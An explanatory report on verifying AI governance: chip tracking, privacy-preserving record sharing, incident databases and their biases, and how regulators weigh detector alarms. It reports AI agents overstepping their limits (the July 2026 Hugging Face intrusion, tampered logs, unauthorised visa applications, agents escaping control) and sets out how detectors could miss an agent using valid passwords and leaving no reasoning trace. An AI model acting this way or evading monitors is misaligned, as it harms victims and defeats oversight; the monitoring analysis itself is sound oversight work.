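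Inspections need less technology but are easier to evade if the owner knows when to expect them. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 permits "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should instead arrive at random or at very short notice, before anyone can move the chips. This seems right, although the bill's wording would not stop the Commerce Department from choosing random dates.

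On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final defense package, as Eastland reported. Congress had not passed the package as of December 5. The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, so the tracking might not start until late 2027.

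Tracking would not reveal who uses a chip. A chip could report from the correct building in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai rented it over the internet. Regulators need the customer checks in the November rule to detect this, and they need tracking to detect chips that have left the building. The committee's text also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would provide no information about the many frontier training runs inside the United States.

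### What compute records cannot show

A regulator could know the location, owner and user of every chip and still not know what the chips were being used for, since the same chips can be used to design a vaccine or a virus. In July 2026, for example, a regulator could not have used power readings from OpenAI's data centers to tell the agents that attacked Hugging Face from agents writing software.

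It is also hard to tell from outside whether a workload is training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify workloads from measurements such as power consumption if a state was trying to disguise them. Temporary access to the code might make it feasible, and other checks could be built into chips or carried out by inspectors under a treaty, but all of these require cooperation. The distinction has also become less clear because, in reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers, much as it would for customers, and the developer then uses the results to train it further.

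Operation counts also don't measure a model's abilities. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models because their data and methods differ. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a compute limit would not show whether the limit addressed the danger.

Critics of compute thresholds argue that this problem is getting worse because developers now improve models so much after the main training run, and because better training methods let them reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a model that required 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would require only 10²⁶ in 2028 and would soon fall below a fixed threshold. Scher and Thiergart themselves describe the size of the main training run as only "sometimes"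 a proxy for risk.

Defenders can reply that a threshold is meant to identify which developers deserve a closer look, not to measure how dangerous their models are. Frontier developers still use enormous amounts of compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and large teams of agents all need chips too, and a regulator would capture these uses if it counted a developer's total capacity rather than only the main training run. The threshold in the November rule already counts computing capacity whether a company uses it for training or for running models.

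This reply is convincing for a new developer on the scale of OpenAI, which will need a great many chips wherever it rents them, but much less so for a small group that downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. That group might need only a few dozen chips, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch thousands of universities and ordinary businesses.

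## Combining confidential records

Compute records are much more informative when someone can compare them with other records. A cloud firm's bill may show that a customer used 5,000 chips on a certain night, while the customer's log shows that its agents were taking a hacking test on those chips. A third company may have found an intruder on its network that night. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect such records, for example by matching reports of harm with logs of a model's reasoning. But each company has reasons to keep its records from the others.

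### Matching the records

The companies first have to agree on what they are counting. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators at the NTSB found that there was no standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) compares counts from two systems. One recorded 390 encounters a month in which a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The other recorded 5.6 a month within 500 feet. Both counts could be right, but adding them together would make no sense because they use different definitions.

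AI developers could have the same trouble with the word "escape". One developer might apply it to any agent that reaches the internet, while another might apply it only to an agent that breaks into someone else's computer.

Next, the companies have to recognise the same customer, model or event under different names. Suppose a developer's log says that agent run 4417 entered an outside server at 4:50 p.m. on July 9, California time. A payroll company in London has a record of a login from an unfamiliar internet address at 12:58 a.m. on July 10. The two records describe the same event, because London is eight hours ahead and the payroll company's clock is eight minutes fast. An analyst could still get three different counts:

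| How the analyst combines the records | Intrusions counted |
|---|---|
| Adds up the reports as filed, one for July 9 and one for July 10 | 2 |
| Converts the time zones, then counts only events that two parties recorded within five minutes of each other | 0 |
| Also corrects the fast clock and links the internet address to run 4417 | 1 |

To link the address to the run, the analyst needs a third record, such as the cloud firm's list of which customer was using that address at the time.

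Duplicates also arise when a developer reports one incident to two authorities, as it may have to do in California and New York from January 2027. A shared incident number would solve this. But an analyst who removes duplicates too eagerly will lose real events, for example by merging break-ins at two companies because the same agent carried them out in the same minute.

After matching the records, the analyst can compute a result, such as the number of intrusions or a developer's total compute. The companies have to decide who may see that result, and they should do so before anyone matches the records, because a company that dislikes the result will want to restrict access to it.

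### Four places to keep the records

| Arrangement | What others learn | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Central government database | Officials can read the full records | The government, to protect the records and keep to the agreed purpose |
| Independent intermediary | The intermediary reads the records; others see its findings | The intermediary's staff and security |
| Queries sent to data that stay with their owners | The asker sees the answers; the owner sees the questions | The owner, to use real and complete data |
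| Cryptographic computation | The agreed result, and anything that follows from it | The software, and enough of the participants not to work together |

A government can order companies to send in their records. Britain's Office for National Statistics can require businesses to submit data, as Stein and colleagues note, and it also receives aggregated figures from payment companies. An official with all the original records can investigate questions nobody anticipated, which is very useful after an unfamiliar kind of incident.

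Combining confidential records in one place means a thief has to break into only that place to steal them all. MeriTalk's *FAA falls short on securing 45 critical systems, OIG says* reports that 38 of 45 high-impact systems at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lacked up-to-date documentation of required security controls. A database of frontier developers' training plans would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence agency as those systems.

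Officials might also use the records for purposes other than the original one. A government that collected usage data to study accidents could later search it for critics, or pass a developer's plans to a favoured competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise power as well as information. A law can prohibit other uses, but a later government can change the law and will already have the data.

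Companies and governments in different countries are even less likely to accept one central database. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) gives this as a reason to consider cryptography for cross-border statistics.

Alternatively, each owner can keep its data and run other people's analyses on it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which the French video site Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server. Outside researchers, who never saw the real data, wrote their analysis code using invented sample data. Dailymotion reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and sent back the result, which was that its algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos.

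EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has allowed similar queries on a non-public dataset used to train a language model. Both projects used PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined.

This arrangement suits researchers better than investigators. The owner sees every question before answering it, so a regulator would reveal what it suspected. The owner could then refuse to answer, or delete awkward records before answering. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs as a possible future feature, and suggest that a law could require companies to answer important questions.

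Answers that each look harmless can reveal a secret when combined. If someone asks for the total spending of 100 customers and then of 99 of them, the difference is what the remaining customer spent. The records' owner therefore has to consider each question together with the earlier ones.

### Aviation's intermediary

Since 2007, the US Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) has combined airlines' confidential data with the FAA's through an independent intermediary. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2025) explains that the intermediary, a federally funded research center at the MITRE Corporation, analyses the data for both sides. Participants sign an agreement that limits disclosure, and the FAA says it will use the information only for safety and not to punish anyone.

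By November 2020, ASIAS participants included 40 airlines, 130 corporate operators and five aircraft manufacturers. The FAA said these airlines accounted for 99% of US air carrier operations that year. ASIAS analysts can combine a plane's flight data, radar track and pilot's report into a single account of the flight, although in 2020 they still did this largely by hand.

One early study combined airlines' records of terrain warnings, which sound when a plane is dangerously close to the ground. The pattern showed that the FAA had set some minimum altitudes badly around several airports, and the FAA corrected them. A single airline might have blamed its pilots, and according to an ASIAS leader, none would have discovered the problem from its own warnings.

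The number of accidents ASIAS has prevented is harder to estimate. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it credits an earlier government and industry program. ASIAS developed from that program and began only near the end of the period.

The Washington collision shows how such a program can fall short, and that someone with authority still has to fix the dangers an intermediary finds. Price found that ASIAS's initial estimates of close encounters near the airport conflicted with later ones. Collision alarms sounded about 15 times a month, but helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were involved. The Army's own safety system listed no near misses there. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA had data showing repeated close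 encounters but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar organisation for frontier AI, with shared definitions of incidents and methods for hiding sensitive details. The organisation could go beyond the Frontier Model Forum's exchange by including cloud firms, victims and smaller developers. But removing a company's name from a report would protect the company less than it protects an airline, because dozens of airlines could have written the same report.

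### Commitments and private matching

Cryptography can reduce how much anyone has to see. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, which lets a company fix the contents of a record now and reveal them later. The company adds a long random number to the record, computes a hash of both and gives the hash to a regulator. Any change to the record would produce a different hash. If there is an investigation, the company hands over the record and the random number, and the regulator recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

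The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a regulator who knew that the record was a number from 0 to 1,000 could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched.

If OpenAI had sent outsiders a daily commitment to its logs in May 2026, the investigators who arrived in July could have checked whether anyone had edited the logs afterward. They still couldn't have known whether a log was accurate when OpenAI committed to it. That would have mattered because the agents had tampered with some records.

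Private set intersection finds the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the rest. Three developers could use it to look for payment details that appear in suspicious accounts at more than one company. Comparing ordinary hashes instead would not be safe enough for some kinds of data. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer could hash them all and work out which ones are on a hashed list.

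*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method for finding addresses that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. The participants share a secret key and use it to turn each address into a number. In the simplest case, where an address needs to appear on only two lists, each participant multiplies that number by its own position in the group.

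Suppose the key turns a certain address into 7. Participant 1 sends a central computer 7, and participant 2 sends 14. The line through the points (1, 7) and (2, 14) crosses the vertical axis at 0, so the central computer can infer that both numbers come from the same address. Participant 3 has a different address that the key turns into 5, so it sends 15. The line through (1, 7) and (3, 15) crosses the axis at 3, so there is no match. The real numbers are so large that accidental matches are extremely unlikely. To make a match require an address to be on three lists, the participants use curves that take three points to determine.

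Participants learn which of their own addresses matched. The central computer learns which participants have a match but not the matching address. This protection fails if a participant gives the central computer the key, although Arpaci and colleagues offer a slower version that better resists such collusion.

The researchers tested the method on real network logs from Canadian research and educational institutions. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, it took 170 seconds, compared with several days for the best earlier method. The institutions' existing security program uses the same matching rule, which catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions. However, the institutions currently send their logs to the program's operator unencrypted.

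A dishonest participant can still put an address on its list just to find out whether the others have it. A developer could do this to learn whether a particular customer also used its rivals' models.

Exact matching also fails when attackers change a few words of a prompt. *BinaryShield* (2025) instead turns suspicious prompts into fingerprints made of ones and zeros, which AI services can compare by counting the digits that differ. Before sharing a fingerprint, a service randomly flips some digits to make the original prompt harder to reconstruct. It keeps each digit with probability e^α ÷ (e^α + 1), where α is a setting the service chooses. At α = 3 it keeps about 95% of the digits, so similar prompts remain recognisable, while at α = 0 it keeps only about half, which makes the fingerprint random and useless for matching.

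### Adding four numbers without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing that data to each other. One of its simplest forms, additive secret sharing, can add up the computation in the training run that a developer split among four cloud firms. The firms provided 78, 78, 78 and 77 units, where a unit is 10²⁴ operations.

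Each firm splits its number into four pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other firms. It picks the first three pieces at random from 0 to 999, then chooses the fourth so that the last three digits of the sum equal its number. For example, Firm A's number is 78, and its pieces are 412, 905, 233 and 528, which add up to 2,078.

| Firm | Its number | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Piece for D |
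|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 412 | 905 | 233 | 528 |
| B | 78 | 67 | 350 | 719 | 942 |
| C | 78 | 884 | 126 | 541 | 527 |
| D | 77 | 295 | 673 | 860 | 249 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | | 658 | 54 | 353 | 246 |

Each firm adds up the pieces in its own column and publishes only the last three digits of the sum. The four published numbers, 658, 54, 353 and 246, add up to 1,311. The last three digits, 311, are the correct total. The run therefore used 3.11 × 10²⁶ operations, well over California's threshold, although no firm has shown its own figure to anyone.

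Firm B has received 905 from firm A, but it can learn nothing about A's number from that piece alone, because it would have been just as likely to receive 905 if the number had been 3 or 600. *PRECAD* (2021) explains that someone missing even one piece of a number learns nothing about it except what the total reveals.

That exception can matter a great deal, because firms B, C and D could work together to subtract their combined 233 units from the total of 311 and get A's figure. With only two firms, each would learn the other's figure. Repeated totals can also reveal a newcomer's figure. If a fifth firm joins in February and the other four know that their own figures haven't changed, they can work it out from the increase. A more complicated calculation could reveal only whether the total was above 100 units, which may be all that a regulator needs.

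A firm might also have to show that it followed the rules. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which.

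With the mathematical equivalent, firm D could prove that the number it entered was the sum of billing records it had already committed to, without showing the records to anyone else.

### Trials and their costs

Governments have used secure multi-party computation mainly for statistics. Employers in Boston have used it to combine payroll data and measure pay gaps between men and women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* reports that participation grew from 69 companies in 2016 to 134, with 156,000 employees, in 2021. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* reports that since May 2025 the technology has also supported a Massachusetts law that requires companies above a certain size to submit payroll data every year. The law is a more useful precedent for AI than the voluntary effort because the companies it covers can't opt out.

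The computing itself can take little time and equipment. In a US Department of Education trial, one analyst with little background in cryptography ran 123 experiments to reproduce student aid statistics. Georgetown University's *A federal government privacy preserving technology demonstration* reports 4.8 hours of computing time on two rented machines and accurate results.

Setting up a project is more expensive. America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Multiparty Computation* lists an award of $1,350,447 for a US case study lasting about a year. The contractor learned that organisations also need administrative agreement, and that cryptography this strong is sometimes overkill. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, is developing a system that national offices could reuse instead of paying for a new one each time. Privacy technology can also save time on approvals. Government Digital Service's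 *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) reports that a British health data team took about two months to complete a process that typically takes more than a year.

Trials with AI developers have used a different tool, the secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the cloud firm that owns the machine can't read what is inside. An outside evaluator can use one to test a developer's model without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions:

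1. One side rents the enclave. Both check a signed hash that identifies the software running in it.
2. They upload the model, the questions and the code for the test.
3. Each side reviews and approves the code.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the result only to the people both sides have agreed on.
5. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 71 seconds were spent moving files and computing. But the trial was small and used only public material, GPT-2 (a model from 2019) and five rows of biology data, so no confidential information was at risk.

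On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computing at less than 5%. It doesn't report the money or staff time required, but it identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

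OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers. This is probably true, but the evaluators had to rely on Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google supplied the model, the cloud service and the service that verified the enclave's software. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted it. A cloud firm that doesn't compete in AI would make a better host.

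The model was also small enough to run on a single H100 chip. The largest models need many linked machines, and Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the method to them. Beers and Toner concluded in 2025 that privacy, security and intellectual property were no longer conclusive excuses for developers to refuse access. That conclusion was premature because the enclave trial had involved only public material at that point. It is more reasonable now for tests of small models, but not yet for tests of the most capable ones.

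### False and missing records

None of these methods guarantees that the underlying records are true. If firm D enters 7 instead of 77, the calculation will run correctly but give a total of 241, which is 70 units too low. A zero-knowledge proof can show that D's entry matches its committed billing records, but D could have falsified those too. Cryptography also cannot find a fifth provider that nobody invited to take part. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking the computing that developers declare from the task of searching for computing they have not declared.

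Confidentiality can make false records harder to notice. An analyst who saw the figures 78, 78, 78 and 7 would probably ask firm D to check its number, but in the secret-sharing calculation nobody sees all four.

Spot checks could restore some of this protection. Suppose each firm commits to its individual billing records and an auditor then opens one in ten at random, comparing them with electricity readings and the customer's payments. If firm D has falsified 20 records, the chance that the auditor picks none of them is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The auditor would see a tenth of the firm's confidential records and would need evidence from someone other than firm D to recognise a false one.

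## Drawing conclusions from incomplete records

Nobody has a complete list of AI incidents to sample from, so anyone who wants to know whether incidents are becoming more common has to start with the ones that somebody noticed and reported. By contrast, an auditor can open one in ten of a cloud firm's billing records because the firm has a list of all of them. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion could similarly draw 100 random messages from the agents' message board.

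### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year. People detect 30% of them and report half of those, which makes 15 reports. The next year only 80 incidents happen, but better monitoring detects 60% of them and a new law leads people to report 70% of those, which makes about 34 reports. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but someone who saw only the reports would think they had more than doubled.

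A rise in reports just after a new reporting law is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, because the law itself can increase reporting. A fall can be a bad sign if it means developers have stopped looking for problems.

The formula also assumes that all incidents are equally likely to be reported, which is doubtful for AI. The makers of a fake video of a prime minister want people to see it, so someone will probably report it. An agent that misuses a password inside a developer's network may leave traces that only the developer can read. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes incident reporting as passive monitoring, since the authority waits for others to send information. The share reported therefore depends on whether those people gain or lose by reporting, and a lawsuit or a change in the law can alter it.

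### What the incident databases count

Two of the main public lists of AI incidents draw on news coverage. Volunteers and staff of a non-profit run one, the AI Incident Database. The other is an automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses both. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, tracks AI systems that ignore instructions or escape their users' control. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory relies on people posting about such incidents on X. A newer list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, covers cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did.

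| List | What it collects | Count | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news, that human editors check | 233 incidents in 2024; 362 in 2025 | Events outside English-language media; obscure events |
| OECD monitor | News stories that AI models sort into incidents and hazards | 435 incidents in January 2026 | Anything the press did not cover |
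| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X, mostly by software developers | More than 1,600 incidents in 2026 | Incidents that users did not notice or post about |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published reports of AI-assisted attacks | 80 attacks in 2025; 177 in 2026 up to November 17 | Attacks that nobody wrote up |

The lists use different units. In August 2026, the OECD's monitor picked up a news story about the more than 300 incidents the Observatory had found in July. The monitor recorded the story as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

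The OECD's monitor can also count an event twice. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gathers articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The same page gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day, about 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. The true number of incidents could have stayed the same if the share that reached the database rose from, say, 10% to 15.5%. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the coverage. These losses compound. If people detect 30% of 100 incidents, journalists cover half of those,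 and 60% of the coverage reaches the database, the database will contain nine of the 100.

The editors' choices also affect which incidents the database records. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a review of the new entries, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted a deliberate search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Comparing the two periods is also unreliable, because Atherton was already searching Balkan media during the earlier one.

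Recent totals can also be too low, because editors keep adding older events. The database's figure for 2025 was 346 in January 2026, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026), and 362 by the time Stanford HAI used it. Counts can fall when journalists lose interest in a topic. An AI Incident Database analysis found that reports about robots fell sharply after 2018, which suggests a change in what journalists chose to cover.

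A similar doubt applies to the Observatory's count, which nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion made headlines in July, and the coverage may have led users to post about disobedient agents they would have ignored a month earlier.

The rise could well be real, since more people are using AI for more things. Surveys provide a partial check because firms can report incidents that journalists missed. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that affected firms had more incidents, although many firms were also hiring AI governance staff that year, who may simply have found more.

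The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor measure of safety, since more stories about AI investments would lower it even if harm did not decrease. Incidents per million hours of use would be a much better measure, but only the developers have the usage figures.

A more basic limitation for frontier AI is that these lists contain very little about what happens inside the companies that build AI, though they contain a good deal about how criminals use it. Atherton put 27 of the 148 new entries under scams and impersonation and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

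### Estimating unseen incidents from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists can give some idea of how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one observer lists 40 incidents and another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first observer has found 12 of the second observer's 30 incidents, or 40%. If those 30 are typical of all incidents, the first observer has found about 40% of the total. Since that observer's list contains 40 incidents, the total must be about 100:

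40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 on neither.

Small lists make this estimate rough. If the true total is 100, chance will put the overlap between 8 and 16 about 95% of the time, giving estimates between 75 and 150. Poor matching also causes errors. An analyst who fails to recognise two of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because the observers used different dates, will estimate a total of 120.

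The method also assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This is very doubtful for AI because the same events attract everyone's attention. Suppose 300 incidents occurred, 50 involving famous companies and 250 obscure. The first observer finds 60% of the famous ones and the second finds 40%, but each finds only 4% of the obscure ones.

| Incidents | True number | First list | Second list | Expected on both |
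|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Obscure | 250 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 30 | About 12 |

The observers again have lists of 40 and 30 incidents with about 12 in common, so they estimate a total of 100. That estimate implies they missed 42 incidents, but they actually missed about 242, and they could not detect the error from the combined totals. They could estimate famous and obscure incidents separately, but the expected overlap for obscure incidents is only 0.4, so they would usually find none on both lists and could not estimate how many there were.

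The problem is worse when one database copies from another. MIT's incident tracker uses an AI model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, which is useful for sorting them. But anyone who treated the tracker as an independent source would find that every incident on one list was also on the other, and conclude that no incidents had been missed. Similarly, 31 of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* are known only through another incident database.

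Observers can also overlap too little for the two-list method to work well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Of every 100 reports in the FAA's database, about seven came from air traffic staff alone, and staff added details to another seven that other people had reported. Staff knew of 14 collisions, and everyone else knew of 93. The two-list method would give a total of 14 × 93 ÷ 7 = 186, which would imply that the database contained only 54% of collisions, compared with the estimated 91%.

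The figures may not cover exactly the same flights, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Perhaps air traffic staff are more likely to file a report when they think nobody else has. AI developers might similarly not bother to report an incident that was already in the news.

The most promising pair of lists for AI would come from developers' logs and victims' server records, because they capture different traces of an event. But when a developer warns a victim, as Anthropic did after its model submitted visa applications to the State Department, the incident goes onto both lists even if the victim would not have detected it alone. An analyst would need to know what each party had found before it heard from the other.

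### Combining several detectors

How much a regulator gains by adding another source of evidence also depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a rule requires developers to cut off internet access during hacking tests. The developer's monitoring software catches 50% of violations, a cloud firm's traffic alarms catch 40%, and outside companies catch 30% by noticing strange activity on their own systems.

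It would be wrong to add these up, since the total of 120% is impossible. If the three detectors work independently, the chance that all of them miss a violation is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together they catch the other 79%, a good result for three mediocre detectors. But some violations may be invisible to all three, such as when an agent uses a valid password, sends very little data and leaves no written reasoning. In the next table, each detector's overall success rate stays the same while the share of violations that none of them could catch varies.

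| Share invisible to all three | Share caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the developer's software catches every violation that anyone could catch, so the other two detectors add nothing. A regulator who knew only the three success rates could not tell which row applied.

Evaluators who depend on one source are likely to share blind spots. If three evaluators all read the log that a developer gives them, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. They may also make the same mistakes if they use the same AI model to read it. Adding a fourth evaluator would probably help less than adding a different kind of record, such as electricity readings or a victim's own files.

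The 50% figure is also doubtful, because companies usually measure a detector by staging violations and counting how many it catches. An agent or employee who wants to avoid detection will choose the methods that the detectors handle worst, so the detectors' success rate in a real case could be much lower.

### What an alarm or its absence means

If violations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detectors are good. Suppose developers run 10,000 tests and break the rule in 2% of them. The three detectors together catch 79% of the violations, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the tests that follow the rule.

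| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 158 | 42 | 200 |
| No violation | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 648 | 9,352 | 10,000 |

Of the 648 alarms, 158 are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 2% to about 24%. That justifies a closer look but not a fine. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 42 ÷ 9,352, or about 0.5%. Revising a probability in light of evidence this way is called Bayesian updating, and the starting 2% is called the prior.

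A second alarm from a separate, equally accurate system would raise the probability from 24% to about 84%, but an alarm that only repeated the first would leave it at 24%. Multiple reports of an attack are therefore stronger evidence when their sources are independent. Of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, while 201 depend on a single publisher.

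The prior matters as much as the evidence. An official who thinks that developers break the rule in 20% of tests would put the probability after the first alarm at 80%, not 24%. Aviation regulators can base a prior on decades of flights, but nobody outside the AI developers knows how many tests take place, so reasonable people can interpret the same alarm differently.

The false alarm rate is also easy to underestimate. If each of the three detectors independently raised a false alarm in 5% of lawful tests, about 14% of lawful tests would trigger at least one false alarm. The chance that an alarm indicated a violation would then be only 10%.

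The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence against a violation when the detectors may have been switched off. If there is a 50% chance that they were off, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a violation only from 2% to about 1.25%. If they were certainly off, the probability stays at 2%.

### Random gaps and selective disclosure

So far we have assumed that every alarm reaches the regulator. Suppose instead that a faulty connection loses half of them at random. The regulator receives fewer alarms, but each is as likely to be genuine as before. If the developer instead reads the alarms first, withholds half of the genuine ones and passes on every false one to appear open, each alarm the regulator receives is less likely to be genuine.

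| | Genuine alarms received | False alarms received | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm arrives | 158 | 490 | 24% |
| Half go missing at random | 79 | 245 | 24% |
| The developer withholds half of the genuine ones | 79 | 490 | 14% |

The selective developer looks more forthcoming because it sends 569 alarms, compared with 324 from the faulty connection. But its regulator will waste more time on false alarms and may come to distrust the detectors.

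Records missing at random also allow estimates that selectively withheld records do not. Suppose a developer runs 100 safety tests and outsiders see 20 results, including two failures. If those 20 were a random sample, the overall failure rate is probably between 2% and 30%, with 10% as the best guess. If the developer chose them, the other 80 tests could all have been passes or all failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. Publishing 40 chosen results would narrow that range, but outsiders would learn more from 20 results they picked at random themselves.

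Developers appear to publish scores selectively rather than at random. Stanford HAI found that almost all the leading developers reported results on standard ability tests, but most of its table of safety and fairness tests was blank. Only one of the models it compared, Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two of those tests. Stanford HAI notes that developers do test safety internally and that some qualities, such as fairness, are hard to measure with a single score. Both points are fair, but neither explains why companies differ so much in whether they report jailbreak resistance, which is easier to compare.

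Fear of lawsuits creates selective gaps in incident records too. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents, but reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years they largely have not. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which record some of the same events without calling them incidents. If a regulator asked such a company for its "AI incidents", the company might truthfully answer that it had none. Asking for all complaints about a given model in a given month would leave less room for interpretation.

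The most serious incidents probably carry the greatest legal risk, so they may be the most likely to go unrecorded, but they are harder to hide if they affect outsiders. Nobody can say in general whether public records make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. METR's four-company review may also omit embarrassing results, because a company that had them could have left without the public knowing.

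### When breaking a rule pays

A developer that knows how inspectors work can take the chance of being caught into account. Suppose it gains G by breaking a rule and escaping detection, and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is p, its expected gain is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero when p = G ÷ (G + L). If the chance is higher, the developer does better by obeying the rule.

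A developer that would lose $50 million in sales by reporting an incident keeps that money if it hides the incident successfully. If someone finds out, it loses the sales anyway and also pays a penalty.

| Penalty | Chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% |
| $3 million | 94% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $450 million | 10% |

The first two rows use the maximum fines in California and, for repeated violations, in New York and Illinois. Three detectors that together found 79% of hidden incidents would not be enough in either case, even if they were always running. A developer could also lose customers and employees, and a court could treat the concealment as evidence against the company. These losses could easily exceed the fine, but they are much harder to predict.

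If an inspection costs $200,000 and finding a violation is worth $10 million to the public, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a violation is above 2%. If developers break the rule less often than that, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, which gives developers a reason to break it again. In this simple game, the two sides settle where developers break the rule 2% of the time and the inspector checks just often enough that developers do equally well by following the rule or breaking it.

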